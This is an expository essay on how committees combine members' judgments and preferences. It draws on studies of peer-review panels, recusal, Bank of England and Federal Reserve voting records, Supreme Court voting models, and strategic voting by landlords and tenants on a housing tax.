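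A candidate's chance of promotion was 78% higher if the committee included the candidate's doctoral adviser or a co-author, 35% higher if it included a colleague from the same university, and 19% higher if it included someone with a weaker tie, such as a professor who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee. Having an adviser or co-author on the committee raised the chance of promotion as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. Committees decided by majority, so an adviser with one vote in seven must usually have won other members' votes, by persuasion or by trading favours.

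Zinovyeva and Bagues then compared the research records of the people who were promoted. Those with a weak tie on the committee published more in the next five years than other successful candidates, which suggests that the acquaintance knew something useful. Those with an adviser, co-author or colleague there had weaker records both before and after the exam. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that advisers' knowledge of virtues that publications don't show, such as a willingness to help colleagues, could explain so large an advantage, because eligible evaluators said in a survey that journal publications mattered most for promotion. In the published version (2015), they conclude that bias outweighs information for these close ties.

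The two studies are compatible. Citing somebody's papers is a fairly distant tie, like sitting on a thesis committee, and in both cases the extra knowledge improved judgments at least as much as bias harmed them. Supervising somebody for years brings more knowledge but apparently much more loyalty.

Neither study looks at the scores of individual members. NIH destroys them after each meeting, so nobody can separate its reviewers' preferences from their judgment, as economists have done with the voting records of central bankers. Individual scores are available from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a computer science conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) uses 10,625 of these rejections to test the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel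 would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

One of Wang's tests closely matches the choice between A and B. Wang paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and exactly the same mean score. In each pair, one paper had at least one score above the level that usually led to acceptance, and the other had none. If such high scores usually came from special knowledge, the first paper should have done better later, but if they came from favouritism or whim, it should have done worse, because its other scores were lower. In the 698 pairs for which Wang could count citations to both papers, the first paper was on average only 0.17 percentile points ahead, with a 95% interval from −2.60 to 2.76. So on average, the mean score seems to give an enthusiastic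 reviewer about the right weight.

Wang also asked which rejected papers a conference should add if it could accept 10% more. Choosing by the mean score picked papers that were 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random draw. Choosing the papers with one unusually keen reviewer, after adjusting for the mean, did no better than the draw. This is limited evidence about panels, because Wang could find citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and an average can hide the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are meant to catch. The reviewers were giving ordinary scores, and might choose more carefully if each had only one ticket to use. The study also doesn't identify reviewers with a student in the competition, so it is a better guide to ordinary disagreement than to a case where the fifth member gives B a 10 and B is the fifth member's student.

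Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a trial that will test this more directly by randomly assigning proposals to reviewers whose expertise is close to the topic or far from it.

### Recusal

Members who recuse themselves because of a conflict of interest take no part in the decision. This is justified if their bias does more harm than their knowledge does good, which the evidence supports for advisers and co-authors but not for people who merely know the work. Funders' rules often follow roughly this pattern, with tighter restrictions for closer connections. UKRI, the main public research funder in Britain, may limit a panellist's access to an application or ask them to leave the room. Wellcome's *Conflicts of interest policy* has three levels of restriction, and the mildest covers cases such as a member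 who works in a different department of the applicant's organisation and doesn't collaborate with them.

Recusal rules work only if people apply them. Spanish law required evaluators to step down if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate, but of the 832 professors whom the lottery assigned to judge their own former doctoral students, only 22 resigned.

Recusal also assumes that the remaining members are neutral. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined 114 applicants for Swedish medical fellowships in 1995 and found a "friendship bonus". Reviewers could not score applicants they were associated with, but the other members gave these applicants 0.22 points more for competence, on a scale from 0 to 4, than equally productive applicants of the same sex. An applicant would have needed 67 more "impact points" from publications to gain as much,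 and the average applicant had 40 in total. The well-connected applicants may have been better in ways that publications don't measure, but courtesy between committee members seems at least as likely. More distant ties may not matter. The Australian medical funder NHMRC checked its rounds from 2021 to 2024 for assessors who favoured applicants from their own state, and found no sign of systematic bias.

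If a member steps aside for one candidate only, as in the Swedish system, they can still affect that candidate's chances by scoring rivals. In the example, a fifth member who cannot score B gives B's rival, A, the lowest of its five scores, which lowers A's mean from 7.25 to 7.0. Where candidates compete directly for one job, it is safer for the member to score nobody.

Strict rules also cause problems in small fields, where the people best able to judge an application have often worked with the applicant. As *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) points out, panels then end up with reviewers who don't know the subject and have to rely on surface signs such as the applicants' prestige. In Li's model, strict rules remove B but make the signal much vaguer.

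### Medians, trimmed means and lotteries

The case for the median goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Karl Pearson recounts in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that Galton took up the question in 1907, using the examples of a jury fixing damages and a committee fixing a sum of money. Galton objected, Pearson explains in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, that the average gives "cranks" voting power in proportion to their crankiness. The median doesn't, so in the example the fifth member could give B any score from 0 to 10 and B's median would still be 6.

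Galton's reasoning treats a vote both as a report of interests and as an estimate. He argues that each member should have equal authority and that a majority would object to any figure other than the median as too high or too low. These are good reasons for a group settling a dispute over money, whoever is right. But his objection to cranks assumes that members can be wrong, and Levy and Peart (2002) accordingly discuss his papers as a contribution to robust estimation, the branch of statistics that deals with unreliable measurements.

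Using the median to estimate merit means assuming that an extreme score is more likely to be a mistake or a favour than a piece of knowledge. Even when nobody is biased, the median is less accurate than the mean if errors follow the normal curve. With five independent errors of this kind, its typical error is about a fifth larger. It also produces more ties, because the median of five whole numbers is a whole number, while the mean can move in steps of a fifth. Feliciani, Morreau and colleagues, in *Designing grant-review panels for better funding decisions*, simulated panels at a national funder and found that procedures that distinguish more finely between proposals led to better choices, judged by agreement with an elite panel. The median also gives limited protection against bias if members cooperate. If the fourth member also gives B a 10, B's median rises to 7, and three allies out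 of five control it completely. Trimmed means, which drop the highest and lowest scores, are a compromise between the mean and the median, but they are also vulnerable to cooperation.

When scores are as close as those of A and B, a committee could also draw lots. Wang notes that the Health Research Council of New Zealand does this in one of its schemes, after reviewers have removed the weak applications. If the scores are estimates, a lottery between candidates whom nobody can tell apart does not lower expected merit, and no member can bias it.

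### Scoring before discussion

Many panels collect separate scores before anyone speaks. This keeps the members' errors independent, which matters for the same reason as it did with the doctors, but it doesn't correct any bias that a member brings to the meeting. Scores can also leave out what a member knows. If the fifth member gives a 10 because of an unpublished result, the others can't learn about that result from the score alone.

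Discussion can bring that out, but it may also pull scores down. In the field experiments reported in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. If the five members compare scores, the fifth is therefore more likely to lower theirs than the others are to raise theirs, whether or not the 10 was right.

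Agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence of accuracy. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that Carpenter and Corvillón compared reviews of proposals for telescope time and found that the typical spread of reviewers' ranks fell from 2.59 before panels met to 2.40 afterwards. But Wang cites a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion were no closer to each other than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores. Panels might sensibly record the first scores, ask members with outlying scores to explain them, and let members change their scores only if they can give a reason.

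### Stated criteria, and whether merit is one thing

Stated criteria are supposed to leave less room for personal aims. NIH reviewers, for example, score an application's significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment. This works if the criteria cover what matters and reviewers apply them in the same way. *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* (2004), by Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard, gives reasons to doubt that they do. It found, as quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), that funders' guidelines were very general and gave panellists no weights for the criteria. Few panellists cared about the guidelines or even knew them. Nearly all cared about originality, which only one of the programmes mentioned.

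Choosing how to combine the scores is also a value judgment. The Swedish medical council multiplied its scores for competence, relevance and method. An applicant with 4, 3 and 2 got 24, and one with 3, 3 and 3 got 27, though both sets add up to 9. Multiplying favoured balanced scores over excellence in one respect, perhaps without anyone on the council noticing.

A deeper objection to treating these committees as estimators is that there may be no single quantity called merit. Suppose two members of a hiring committee agree that candidate C deserves 9 for research and 5 for teaching, and candidate D deserves 6 and 9. One member gives research 70% of the weight and prefers C, by 7.8 to 6.9. The other gives it 40% and prefers D, by 7.8 to 6.6. Neither is biased or mistaken about the candidates. Like the utilitarian and the egalitarian in the town budget example, they both have agent-neutral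 aims but different standards.

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 randomised experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) argues that specialists with different knowledge notice different features of the same work, so their disagreements need not come from noise or bias. Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at rejecting unacceptable work than at ranking good work, as we would expect if reviewers agree about serious faults but weigh virtues differently.

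The objection also affects how to read the evidence on bias. Li's B is whatever makes reviewers favour their own area at a given level of quality, where quality is measured by publications and citations. Reviewers would therefore appear biased in the data whether they sincerely thought their area's questions were more important than citations reveal or just wanted the area to have more money.

An employer can remove much of the difficulty by settling the weights beforehand. If the department has decided that it mainly needs a teacher, then D is the better candidate for this job, and a member who votes for C out of admiration for C's research has answered the wrong question. A committee that starts without agreed weights has to both estimate what each candidate is like and settle what the department wants. The median is a fair way to settle the weights, for the reasons Galton gave. But if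 B's 10 came from the only member who cares about teaching, taking the median of the candidates' overall scores would treat that member as a crank.

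## Central bankers and Supreme Court justices: separating judgment from preference in voting records

The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted at every meeting, and the votes of US Supreme Court justices are also public. Unlike juries, these bodies leave long voting records because the same few people vote together for years, so researchers can use the records to study why members disagree. Two members who vote differently may have judged the facts differently, or they may have judged the facts alike but differ in how much they mind each possible mistake.

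Much research on courts considers only preferences. A widely used method, from the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, gives each justice a position on a scale and explains every vote by that position. Roosevelt Forward's *The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (2026) uses a similar model. In these models a vote only reports a preference, and no justice can misjudge a case. Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*, proposed a model in which justices have preferences but can also be right or wrong, and economists have since applied it to central banks.

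### Accuracy and leaning

Suppose a committee has to choose between two interest rates. Let ω be 1 if the higher rate is right and 0 if the lower one is. Nobody knows ω, but public evidence gives the higher rate a probability q of being right. Each member i also has a private assessment, or signal:

s_i = ω + σ_i × ε_i

where ε_i is a random error from the standard normal curve, independent of the other members' errors. A small σ_i means an accurate member.

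Members also have leanings. Member i loses θ_i if the committee wrongly picks the lower rate and 1 − θ_i if it wrongly picks the higher one. Like a juror with a standard of reasonable doubt, the member votes for the higher rate when its probability of being right is above 1 − θ_i. Members with a high θ are "hawks", who mind inflation more, and members with a low θ are "doves". Combining the public evidence with the signal gives a rule: vote for the higher rate if

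s_i ≥ ½ − σ_i² × [ln(θ_i/(1 − θ_i)) + ln(q/(1 − q))]

Here are four members who follow this rule when q is ½:

| Member | Votes for the higher rate when it is right | Votes for the higher rate when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk (θ = 0.65, σ = 0.5) | 90% | 24% |
| Dove (θ = 0.35, σ = 0.5) | 76% | 10% |
| More accurate (θ = 0.5, σ = 0.4) | 89% | 11% |
| Less accurate (θ = 0.5, σ = 0.6) | 80% | 20% |

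The hawk votes for the higher rate more often than the dove whether or not it is right. The more accurate member votes for it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If a researcher knows the two percentages for a member, call them a and b, accuracy follows from

1/σ = z(a) − z(b)

where z(x) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share x of the area below it. For the hawk, z(0.90) − z(0.24) is about 2, so σ is 0.5. The member's cutoff for the signal is −σ × z(b), and the voting rule then gives θ.

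### Grading voters without the answers

The researcher doesn't know which rate was right, even afterwards, and so can't simply count correct votes. The solution is to look at how often members agree. Take three members with independent errors, each equally accurate whichever rate is right, and let p_i be the probability that member i is right. For members i and j, the formula for how often a judge and an expert agree, from the doctors' case, is equivalent to

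2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

Suppose A and B agree in 74% of meetings, A and C in 66%, and B and C in 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the three products, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p_A − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

The square root could also be negative, which would make A right only 10% of the time, so the researcher has to assume that members do better than chance. The method also needs several voters because, as Iaryczower and Shum point out, nobody could separate ideology from information with only one.

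The full method allows each member a different error rate in each state of the world. Nine justices can vote in 2⁹ = 512 patterns, from which the researcher has to estimate only 19 numbers: two for each justice and one for the prior probability. Changes in public evidence also help with the estimation, because accurate members respond to them less.

The method's weakness is that it counts agreement as accuracy. If eight members misread a rise in oil prices in the same way and one reads it correctly, the dissenter gets the lower accuracy score. Iaryczower and Shum accept that the method seems to penalise "maverick" justices, and they try to reduce the problem by controlling for the characteristics of cases and justices.

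### The Bank of England

Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, applied the method to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. Five of its nine members are internal, meaning they are also Bank executives. The finance minister appoints the other four from outside. The Bank asks each member to vote for the rate most likely to achieve the inflation target, and the majority decides.

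The study covers 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. At least one member dissented in 64% of them. To measure the public evidence, Hansen and colleagues relied mainly on a Reuters survey that asked 30 to 50 market economists to predict each decision. When a vote was unanimous, they took the two rates that the economists thought likeliest as the options on the table. They did not have enough votes to estimate each member separately, so they compared groups:

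| | σ | θ | Probability needed to vote for the higher rate | Votes for it when it is right | Votes for it when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal members | 0.39 | 0.65 | 35% | 94% | 15% |
| External members | 0.54 | 0.34 | 66% | 71% | 10% |

(The last two columns follow from the estimates when the public evidence is evenly balanced.)

Earlier studies had found external members more dovish. The new finding was that they were also less accurate, perhaps because most of them served part-time and had less control over the staff's work. Members who had previously worked in central banking were more hawkish than the rest, whether they were internal or external. Neither accuracy nor leaning differed significantly by age, career or whether members had a PhD.

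In this model, two internal members who both have the leaning and accuracy shown in the table would still vote differently in about 19% of evenly balanced meetings, only because their assessments differ.

The estimates also help to interpret a split vote. An internal member is about 13 times as likely to vote for the lower rate when it is right as when it is wrong. For an external member the ratio is only about 3, because external members are more dovish and vote for low rates more readily. If four internal members vote for the lower rate and the fifth joins the four external members in voting for the higher one, the higher rate wins five to four. But if the public evidence was balanced and the members' errors were independent, the odds are nearly two to one that the lower rate is right.

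### How many members are enough?

Hansen and colleagues used the estimates to simulate committees of different sizes. Their measure was the probability of a correct decision, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. This fits the Bank's official target, since the Bank treats missing it in either direction as equally serious. With evenly balanced public evidence, their rounded estimates give:

| Members | All internal | All external |
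|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 95.9% |

Going from one internal member to five adds about nine percentage points, and going from five to nine adds about one. When members are less accurate, the gains continue to larger committee sizes. A committee of neutral non-experts with σ = 1 would need around 30 people to match five internal members.

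Hansen and colleagues suggest that the European Central Bank's 24-member Governing Council may be too big, since large committees are also harder to run and make it easier for members to leave the work to others. They add that economies with large regional differences might need larger committees. Their simulations assume that members' errors are independent, but members read the same staff forecasts, so the gains from adding people probably end even sooner than the table implies.

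The simulations gave little support to the economist Alan Blinder's argument that dovish external members could balance hawkish internal ones. When the public evidence favours the higher rate, hawks pay too little attention to private evidence against it, and a large committee of external members does as well as one of internal members. When the public evidence favours the lower rate, the internal committee's lead grows. On average the two effects roughly cancel out.

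### The same votes under a different assumption

All these figures assume that members vote sincerely, as though each were deciding alone. In an earlier version, *How Experts Decide*, Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2013) reported that differences in preference become very small if members vote strategically, like the jurors who consider what a pivotal vote implies. If they do, θ is 0.54 for internal members and 0.51 for external ones, a gap of 0.02 before rounding, compared with a gap of 0.30 under sincere voting.

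The accuracy estimates don't change, because a researcher gets σ and each member's cutoff from a and b without assuming anything about how members reason. Only the final step, inferring each member's leaning from their cutoff, depends on whether members think about ties.

The gap shrinks partly because internal and external members have different colleagues. A strategic member considers what would be true if the other eight split four to four. For an internal member, those eight are four internals and four externals, but for an external member they are five internals and three externals. Internals vote for the higher rate more readily, so a tie among a group with more internals is weaker evidence for that rate. With balanced public evidence and the voting percentages above, a tie multiplies the odds that the higher rate is right by about 2.6 from an internal member's position and about 1.1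 from an external member's. An external member who reasons this way will be less inclined to vote for the higher rate than an internal member with the same leaning.

Votes alone therefore can't establish that the internals were hawks. Hansen and colleagues tested the two assumptions by predicting votes they had left out of the estimation. The sincere model's predictions were closer, but only by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. I trust the finding about accuracy more than the one about leanings.

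### The Supreme Court

Iaryczower and Shum's data cover 5,390 cases from 1953 to 2008 in which all nine justices voted. The justices judge whether the law favours the plaintiff (here, the side that brought the appeal) or the defendant, whereas central bankers judge whether the interest rate should be higher or lower. A justice votes for the plaintiff when they put the probability that the law favours the plaintiff above a threshold π. Both π and the justice's accuracy can vary with the type of case, the parties, and the justice's background.

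"The Value of Information in the Court" measures how much information matters by the probability that a justice's actual vote differs from the vote they would cast knowing only the general type of case. This probability, called FLEX, averages 44%. For example, in economic cases between private parties in 1994–2004, where the lower courts agreed and the dispute was about the meaning of a federal statute, the prior probability that the law favoured the plaintiff was 0.61. Justice Breyer's threshold for voting for the plaintiff was 0.47, so he initially leaned towards the plaintiff. He voted for the plaintiff in an estimated 93% of cases where the law favoured the plaintiff and 14% of the others, so he voted for the defendant, against his initial leaning, in 38% of cases.

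Ideology did not necessarily decide the other 56% of votes. A neutral justice who never made a mistake would also start on the plaintiff's side in these economic cases, and would switch in only 39% of them, because the first impression would be right in the rest. FLEX can also jump when a threshold moves slightly. Justice Stevens's threshold was 0.63, just above the prior, so he started on the defendant's side and had a FLEX of 56%. With a threshold of 0.60, which is within the margin of error, the same votes would give a FLEX of 44%.

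Politics may also be inflating the 44%, because the estimates behind it account for who the parties were but not for which side was liberal. A justice who always backed the liberal side would vote for plaintiffs in some cases and defendants in others, and could look responsive to the facts. When Iaryczower and Shum accounted for which side was liberal, the average threshold of Republican appointees in economic cases was 0.42 if the plaintiff's cause was conservative and 0.62 if it was liberal. The thresholds of Democratic appointees in these cases hardly changed.

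FLEX fell by about 40% in economic and federalism cases between the Warren Court of the 1950s and 1960s and the Roberts Court, which began in 2005. It fell by about 20% in basic rights cases and about 16% in criminal cases, but only under Chief Justices Rehnquist and Roberts. Iaryczower and Shum link the decline to the Senate's rejection of Robert Bork's nomination in 1987, after which confirmations became more political. That is plausible, but the Court also chooses which cases to hear, and the method can't fully separate a change in the cases from a change in the justices' prior beliefs.

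Iaryczower and Shum also tested whether justices pool what they know before voting. If they do, and one justice votes for the plaintiff while another votes for the defendant, the first must have the lower threshold for siding with the plaintiff. The two could then never split the opposite way in a similar case. Among 41 similar basic rights cases from 1994–2004, 68 of the 72 possible violations occurred. Iaryczower and Shum take this as strong evidence that justices share little information. It could also mean that the cases were less similar than they looked, since the liberal side was presumably the plaintiff in some and the defendant in others.

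Finally, they asked what would happen if the Court could rule against a defendant only unanimously. They estimate that under majority rule the Court has decided fewer than 2% of typical basic rights cases wrongly since 1971. If the justices of 1994–2004 had voted as they did but under a unanimity rule, plaintiffs with the law on their side would have won only 29% of the time, and about 40% of all decisions would have been wrong. If the justices had voted strategically, the Court would also have ruled wrongly for the plaintiff more often than under majority rule, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory of juries predicts.

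Later work has questioned how much justices differ. The original estimates did not allow a justice's accuracy to affect their response to the prior, although the theory implies that it should. Hansen, McMahon and Srisuma (2015) corrected this in *Estimating Bayesian Decision Problems with Heterogeneous Expertise*, and the variation between justices in rights cases fell to about an eighth of its former size for leanings and about a sixth for σ.

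A justice's leaning may also vary from case to case. Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022) found that a justice's ideology predicts their vote better when that vote is pivotal, especially when it matters for setting a clear precedent. A justice may vote on the merits when the result is already settled and give more weight to ideology when it isn't.

### What "preference" means in these models

Members of the Bank's committee differ in their preferences only over how bad one mistake is compared with the other. They represent no interest group, and in the model they gain nothing from being hawks or doves. Each cares about the economy as a whole, so their aims are agent-neutral, but they apply different standards, like the jurors who disagreed about reasonable doubt.

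Some of what the models count as preference may reflect prior belief rather than value. The voting rule adds the term for leaning to the term for prior belief, so a member with θ = 0.65 who thinks both rates equally likely to be right will always vote like an equally accurate neutral member who starts out 65% confident in the higher rate. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) notes that studies of this kind attribute such differences to preferences by assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Iaryczower and Shum tried to let both preferences and prior beliefs vary and got poorly behaved estimates.

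Records of what members said can help separate judgment from preference where votes alone can't. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) coded the 1966–1990 discussions of the US Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. According to a summary published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, members disagreed mainly because they saw the economic trade-offs differently, and less because of differences in their stated goals or access to information. Hawks and doves had different views about how strongly interest rates affect prices and output. Those are beliefs about facts, and they can be mistaken. If the same is true at the Bank of England, its members' votes are estimates to a greater extent than the figures for θ suggest.

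The models also assume that everyone would vote the same way if they knew the right answer. This is reasonable for interest rate decisions guided by an official target. It is harder to accept for a court whose members have different theories of how to read a constitution. Two such justices could know everything about a case and still disagree, and the models have to treat this as a difference in thresholds or as error.

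### Reputations and home districts at the Federal Reserve

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), the newest version of the model, adds a motive that really is self-regarding. It covers 347 FOMC meetings from 1970 to 2008 and uses the rates that members recommended in discussion, because most disagreement does not show up in formal votes. While 22% of recommendations differed from the final decision, only 7% of formal votes did. Seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional banks attend the meetings. The typical governor was more dovish and more accurate than the typical president.

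In this model, members also want outsiders to think them competent. Researchers can't separate this wish from a leaning using one set of votes, because a member who votes moderately may be a moderate or a hawk who wants to look impartial. But in 1993 members unexpectedly learned that the public would be able to read transcripts of their discussions, and the change in their behaviour allowed Iaryczower and colleagues to estimate the two motives separately. They found that members who cared about their reputations suppressed their leanings, which slightly improved recommendations overall but led to more mistakes in booms. So the wish to be thought competent, though agent-relative, made the members' votes better estimates overall.

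Loyalty to a home district is another possible agent-relative aim. After 1993, the typical regional president recommended a rate 0.14 percentage points above the adopted rate when unemployment in the district was far below the national level, and 0.14 points below it when district unemployment was far above. This could be good judgment, since local conditions are evidence about the national economy. But Fos and Xu (2025), in *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?*, found that economic conditions in the voting presidents' districts affected the national interest rate and that conditions in the other districts did not. Only some of the presidents can vote at any one time, but all of them attend and speak, so they could supply local evidence without a vote. It seems more likely that the voting presidents were partly reporting what was good for their own districts.

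## Landlords and tenants voting on a housing tax: a shared fact and opposed interests

Voters' preferences can depend on the same unknown fact in opposite ways. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a community voting on a housing tax. Nobody knows whether the tax would raise or lower rents. Landlords want it if it would raise rents, and tenants want it if it would lower them.

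Each resident has a hunch, formed from public information and personal experience, about whether the tax would raise or lower rents. If it would raise them, 90% of residents expect a rise, and if it would lower them, 40% still do. Given the tax's true effect, the hunches are independent, and landlords guess no better than tenants.

The *informed majority decision* is the option that more than half of the voters would favour if they knew the facts. Suppose 60% of the residents are landlords. The informed majority decision is then to accept the tax if it would raise rents and reject it if it would lower them.

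If everybody votes on their hunch, landlords who expect a rise vote to accept, and so do tenants who expect a fall. The share voting to accept is

- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% if rents would rise
- 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% if rents would fall

In a large community the real shares will be close to these, so the tax passes exactly when the landlords would want it to. But the two results are only 10 points apart, whereas if only landlords voted, the results would be 50 points apart, at 90% and 40%. The tenants' votes cancel most of the information in the landlords' votes, and if the groups were the same size, the count would be the same whatever the truth.

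A landlord's vote to accept the tax is evidence that it would raise rents, while a tenant's vote to accept is evidence that it would lower them. The ballots contain estimates of the tax's effect on rents, but nobody can tell what those estimates are without knowing the voters' interests.

The informed majority decision also does not always do the most good. Outnumbered tenants would lose even if they had much more at stake than the landlords, like the household with the flooding cellar on the private road.

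### What the tenants can do about it

The tenants lose whenever the vote follows the facts, so they have a reason to prevent that. Suppose they all vote to accept, whatever their hunches. If rents would fall, the tax gets 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 64% of the vote and passes, which is what the tenants want. If rents would rise, it also passes, but the tenants would have lost anyway.

The landlords can respond by voting to accept less often, and the tenants can then change their plan again:

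| Landlords | Tenants | Accept, if rents would rise | Accept, if rents would fall | Landlords get their way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on their hunches | Vote on their hunches | 58% | 48% | In both cases |
| Vote on their hunches | All accept | 94% | 64% | Only if rents would rise |
| Accept on 30% of hunches of a rise, otherwise reject | All accept | 56% | 47% | In both cases |
| Accept on 30% of hunches of a rise, otherwise reject | All reject | 16% | 7% | Only if rents would fall |
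| Vote on their hunches | All reject | 54% | 24% | In both cases |

From the last row, the tenants can return to accepting as a block, and the cycle starts again. Whichever side moves last does better. Landlords who know the tenants' plan can always beat it, because enough of them can vote the opposite way to cancel every tenant's vote, leaving the remaining 20% of the community to decide the outcome by voting on their hunches. Tenants who know the landlords' plan can always win in one of the two cases.

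Deng and colleagues therefore ask when a *strong* equilibrium exists, meaning a set of voting plans that no group can gain by abandoning together. The pivotal juror considers one vote at a time, but landlords and tenants can organise, and a bloc of tenants can change a result that no single tenant could.

### How large a majority is safe

To be safe from any plan the tenants might adopt, the landlords must be able to win with their votes alone. If they vote on their hunches, 90% of them choose the right option when rents would rise, but only 60% do when rents would fall. The tenants will exploit the weaker case. If landlords make up a share α of the community, the right option then gets a majority only if 0.6α > 0.5, so landlords would have to be more than 83% of the community.

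They can do better by evening out the two cases. Suppose that landlords who expect a fall always reject, and those who expect a rise accept with probability x. The share of landlords voting for the right option is 0.9x if rents would rise and 1 − 0.4x if they would fall. These are equal when x = 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and the share is then

M = 0.9/1.3 ≈ 0.69

The landlords are safe if αM is above ½, which requires α to be above 1.3/1.8, or about 72%. This agrees with the general threshold that Deng and colleagues prove for majority voting. If a is the probability of expecting a rise when rents would rise, and b the probability of expecting one when they would fall, the majority must be larger than

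(a + b)/(2a)

when a + b is at least 1. (When it is less than 1, the same formula applies with the probabilities of expecting a fall.) Above the threshold, strong equilibria exist, and in a large community all of them produce the informed majority decision almost certainly. At or below it there are none. With 60% landlords the theory therefore doesn't predict that the tenants will win. It predicts no settled result.

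Better evidence lowers the threshold. If 95% of residents expected a rise when one was coming and only 10% expected one when it was not, a majority of about 55% would be safe. A credible independent study of the tax could help the landlords more than a few extra votes, and the tenants would have reason to cast doubt on it even if they believed it.

Landlords and tenants have opposite preferences once they know how the tax will affect rents, but they may agree before they know. Suppose that each resident gains 1 from the tax if it moves rents in their favour and loses 5 if it doesn't, and that rents are equally likely to rise or fall. Everyone would then expect to lose 2 from the tax, so without further evidence they would all vote against it. With similar stakes, Deng and colleagues construct a three-voter case in which both sides would gain if everyone stopped basing their votes on the evidence.

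The 72% threshold also assumes that the tenants can organise all their votes. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where no group above a certain size can coordinate. In the last row of the table, all the tenants reject the tax and the landlords win in both cases. No tenant can gain by changing their vote alone. To pass the tax when rents would fall, the tenants need to add 26 points to its 24% support, so about two thirds of them would have to switch together. Adjusting how the landlords vote can raise this requirement slightly, and the paper's formula gives a limit of 27.8% of all voters. If no group that large can coordinate, a stable result that favours the landlords exists. With these hunches, the limit is still 12.5% of voters when the majority is barely above half.

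### Asking about facts and preferences separately

An ordinary ballot combines a voter's belief about rents with the voter's interest in them. One remedy is to ask for the two separately. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, design such a procedure and illustrate it with a university department deciding whether to hire a candidate. Each member chooses one of four statements:

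- I want to accept the candidate whatever my colleagues think.
- I want to reject the candidate whatever my colleagues think.
- Having met the candidate, I am more inclined to accept than I was before.
- Having met the candidate, I am more inclined to reject than I was before.

Members who choose either of the last two also predict what percentage of the department will choose a statement in favour of accepting. If a majority of the department is firmly for the candidate, or a majority is firmly against, that majority decides. Otherwise the department hires the candidate if the share of favourable answers is above the *median prediction*. The median includes a prediction of 0% for each firm supporter and 100% for each firm opponent.

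To see why the prediction helps, suppose that strong and weak candidates are equally common, and that a strong candidate impresses 90% of interviewers and a weak one 60%. Suppose also that 20% of the department are firm supporters, 10% are firm opponents, and 70% want to hire only a strong candidate. If these 70% vote on their impressions, a strong candidate gets 83% of the votes and a weak one gets 62%, so the department would hire either one.

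Under the new procedure, a member who was impressed thinks there is a 60% chance that the candidate is strong and expects about 75% of answers to be favourable. A member who wasn't impressed expects about 66%. The median prediction is about 75% whether the candidate is strong or weak. A strong candidate gets 83% favourable answers and a weak one gets 62%, so the department hires only the strong one, whose share exceeds the median prediction. This corrects for the tendency of most candidates to interview well. Prelec and others had earlier used this "surprisingly popular" test to find correct answers among people who had no stake in them.

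Firm supporters can't gain by lying, because the procedure already counts them as favourable and assigns them the prediction that helps the candidate most. Members whose choice depends on the candidate's quality almost always get the result they want, so they have no reason to lie either. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that in a large department answering honestly is very nearly a strong equilibrium.

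Their procedure doesn't cover the housing tax, because everyone in the department who responds to the facts responds in the same direction. Some members may still find a weak candidate good enough, but nobody would like the candidate more for being weak. Deng and colleagues adapt the idea to opposed groups. Residents say whether they are landlords or tenants and whether they expect rents to rise or fall. The procedure infers the truth from whether the share who report expecting a fall is above a cut-off, then chooses what the larger group would want.

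The cut-off is the probability of expecting a fall when rents would fall, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of expecting a rise when rents would rise. With these hunches it is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. Residents supply this figure too, and the procedure takes the median, which an outnumbered group can't control. (They needn't do the arithmetic, since simpler questions about how likely a rise is and what other people expect are enough to calculate it.)

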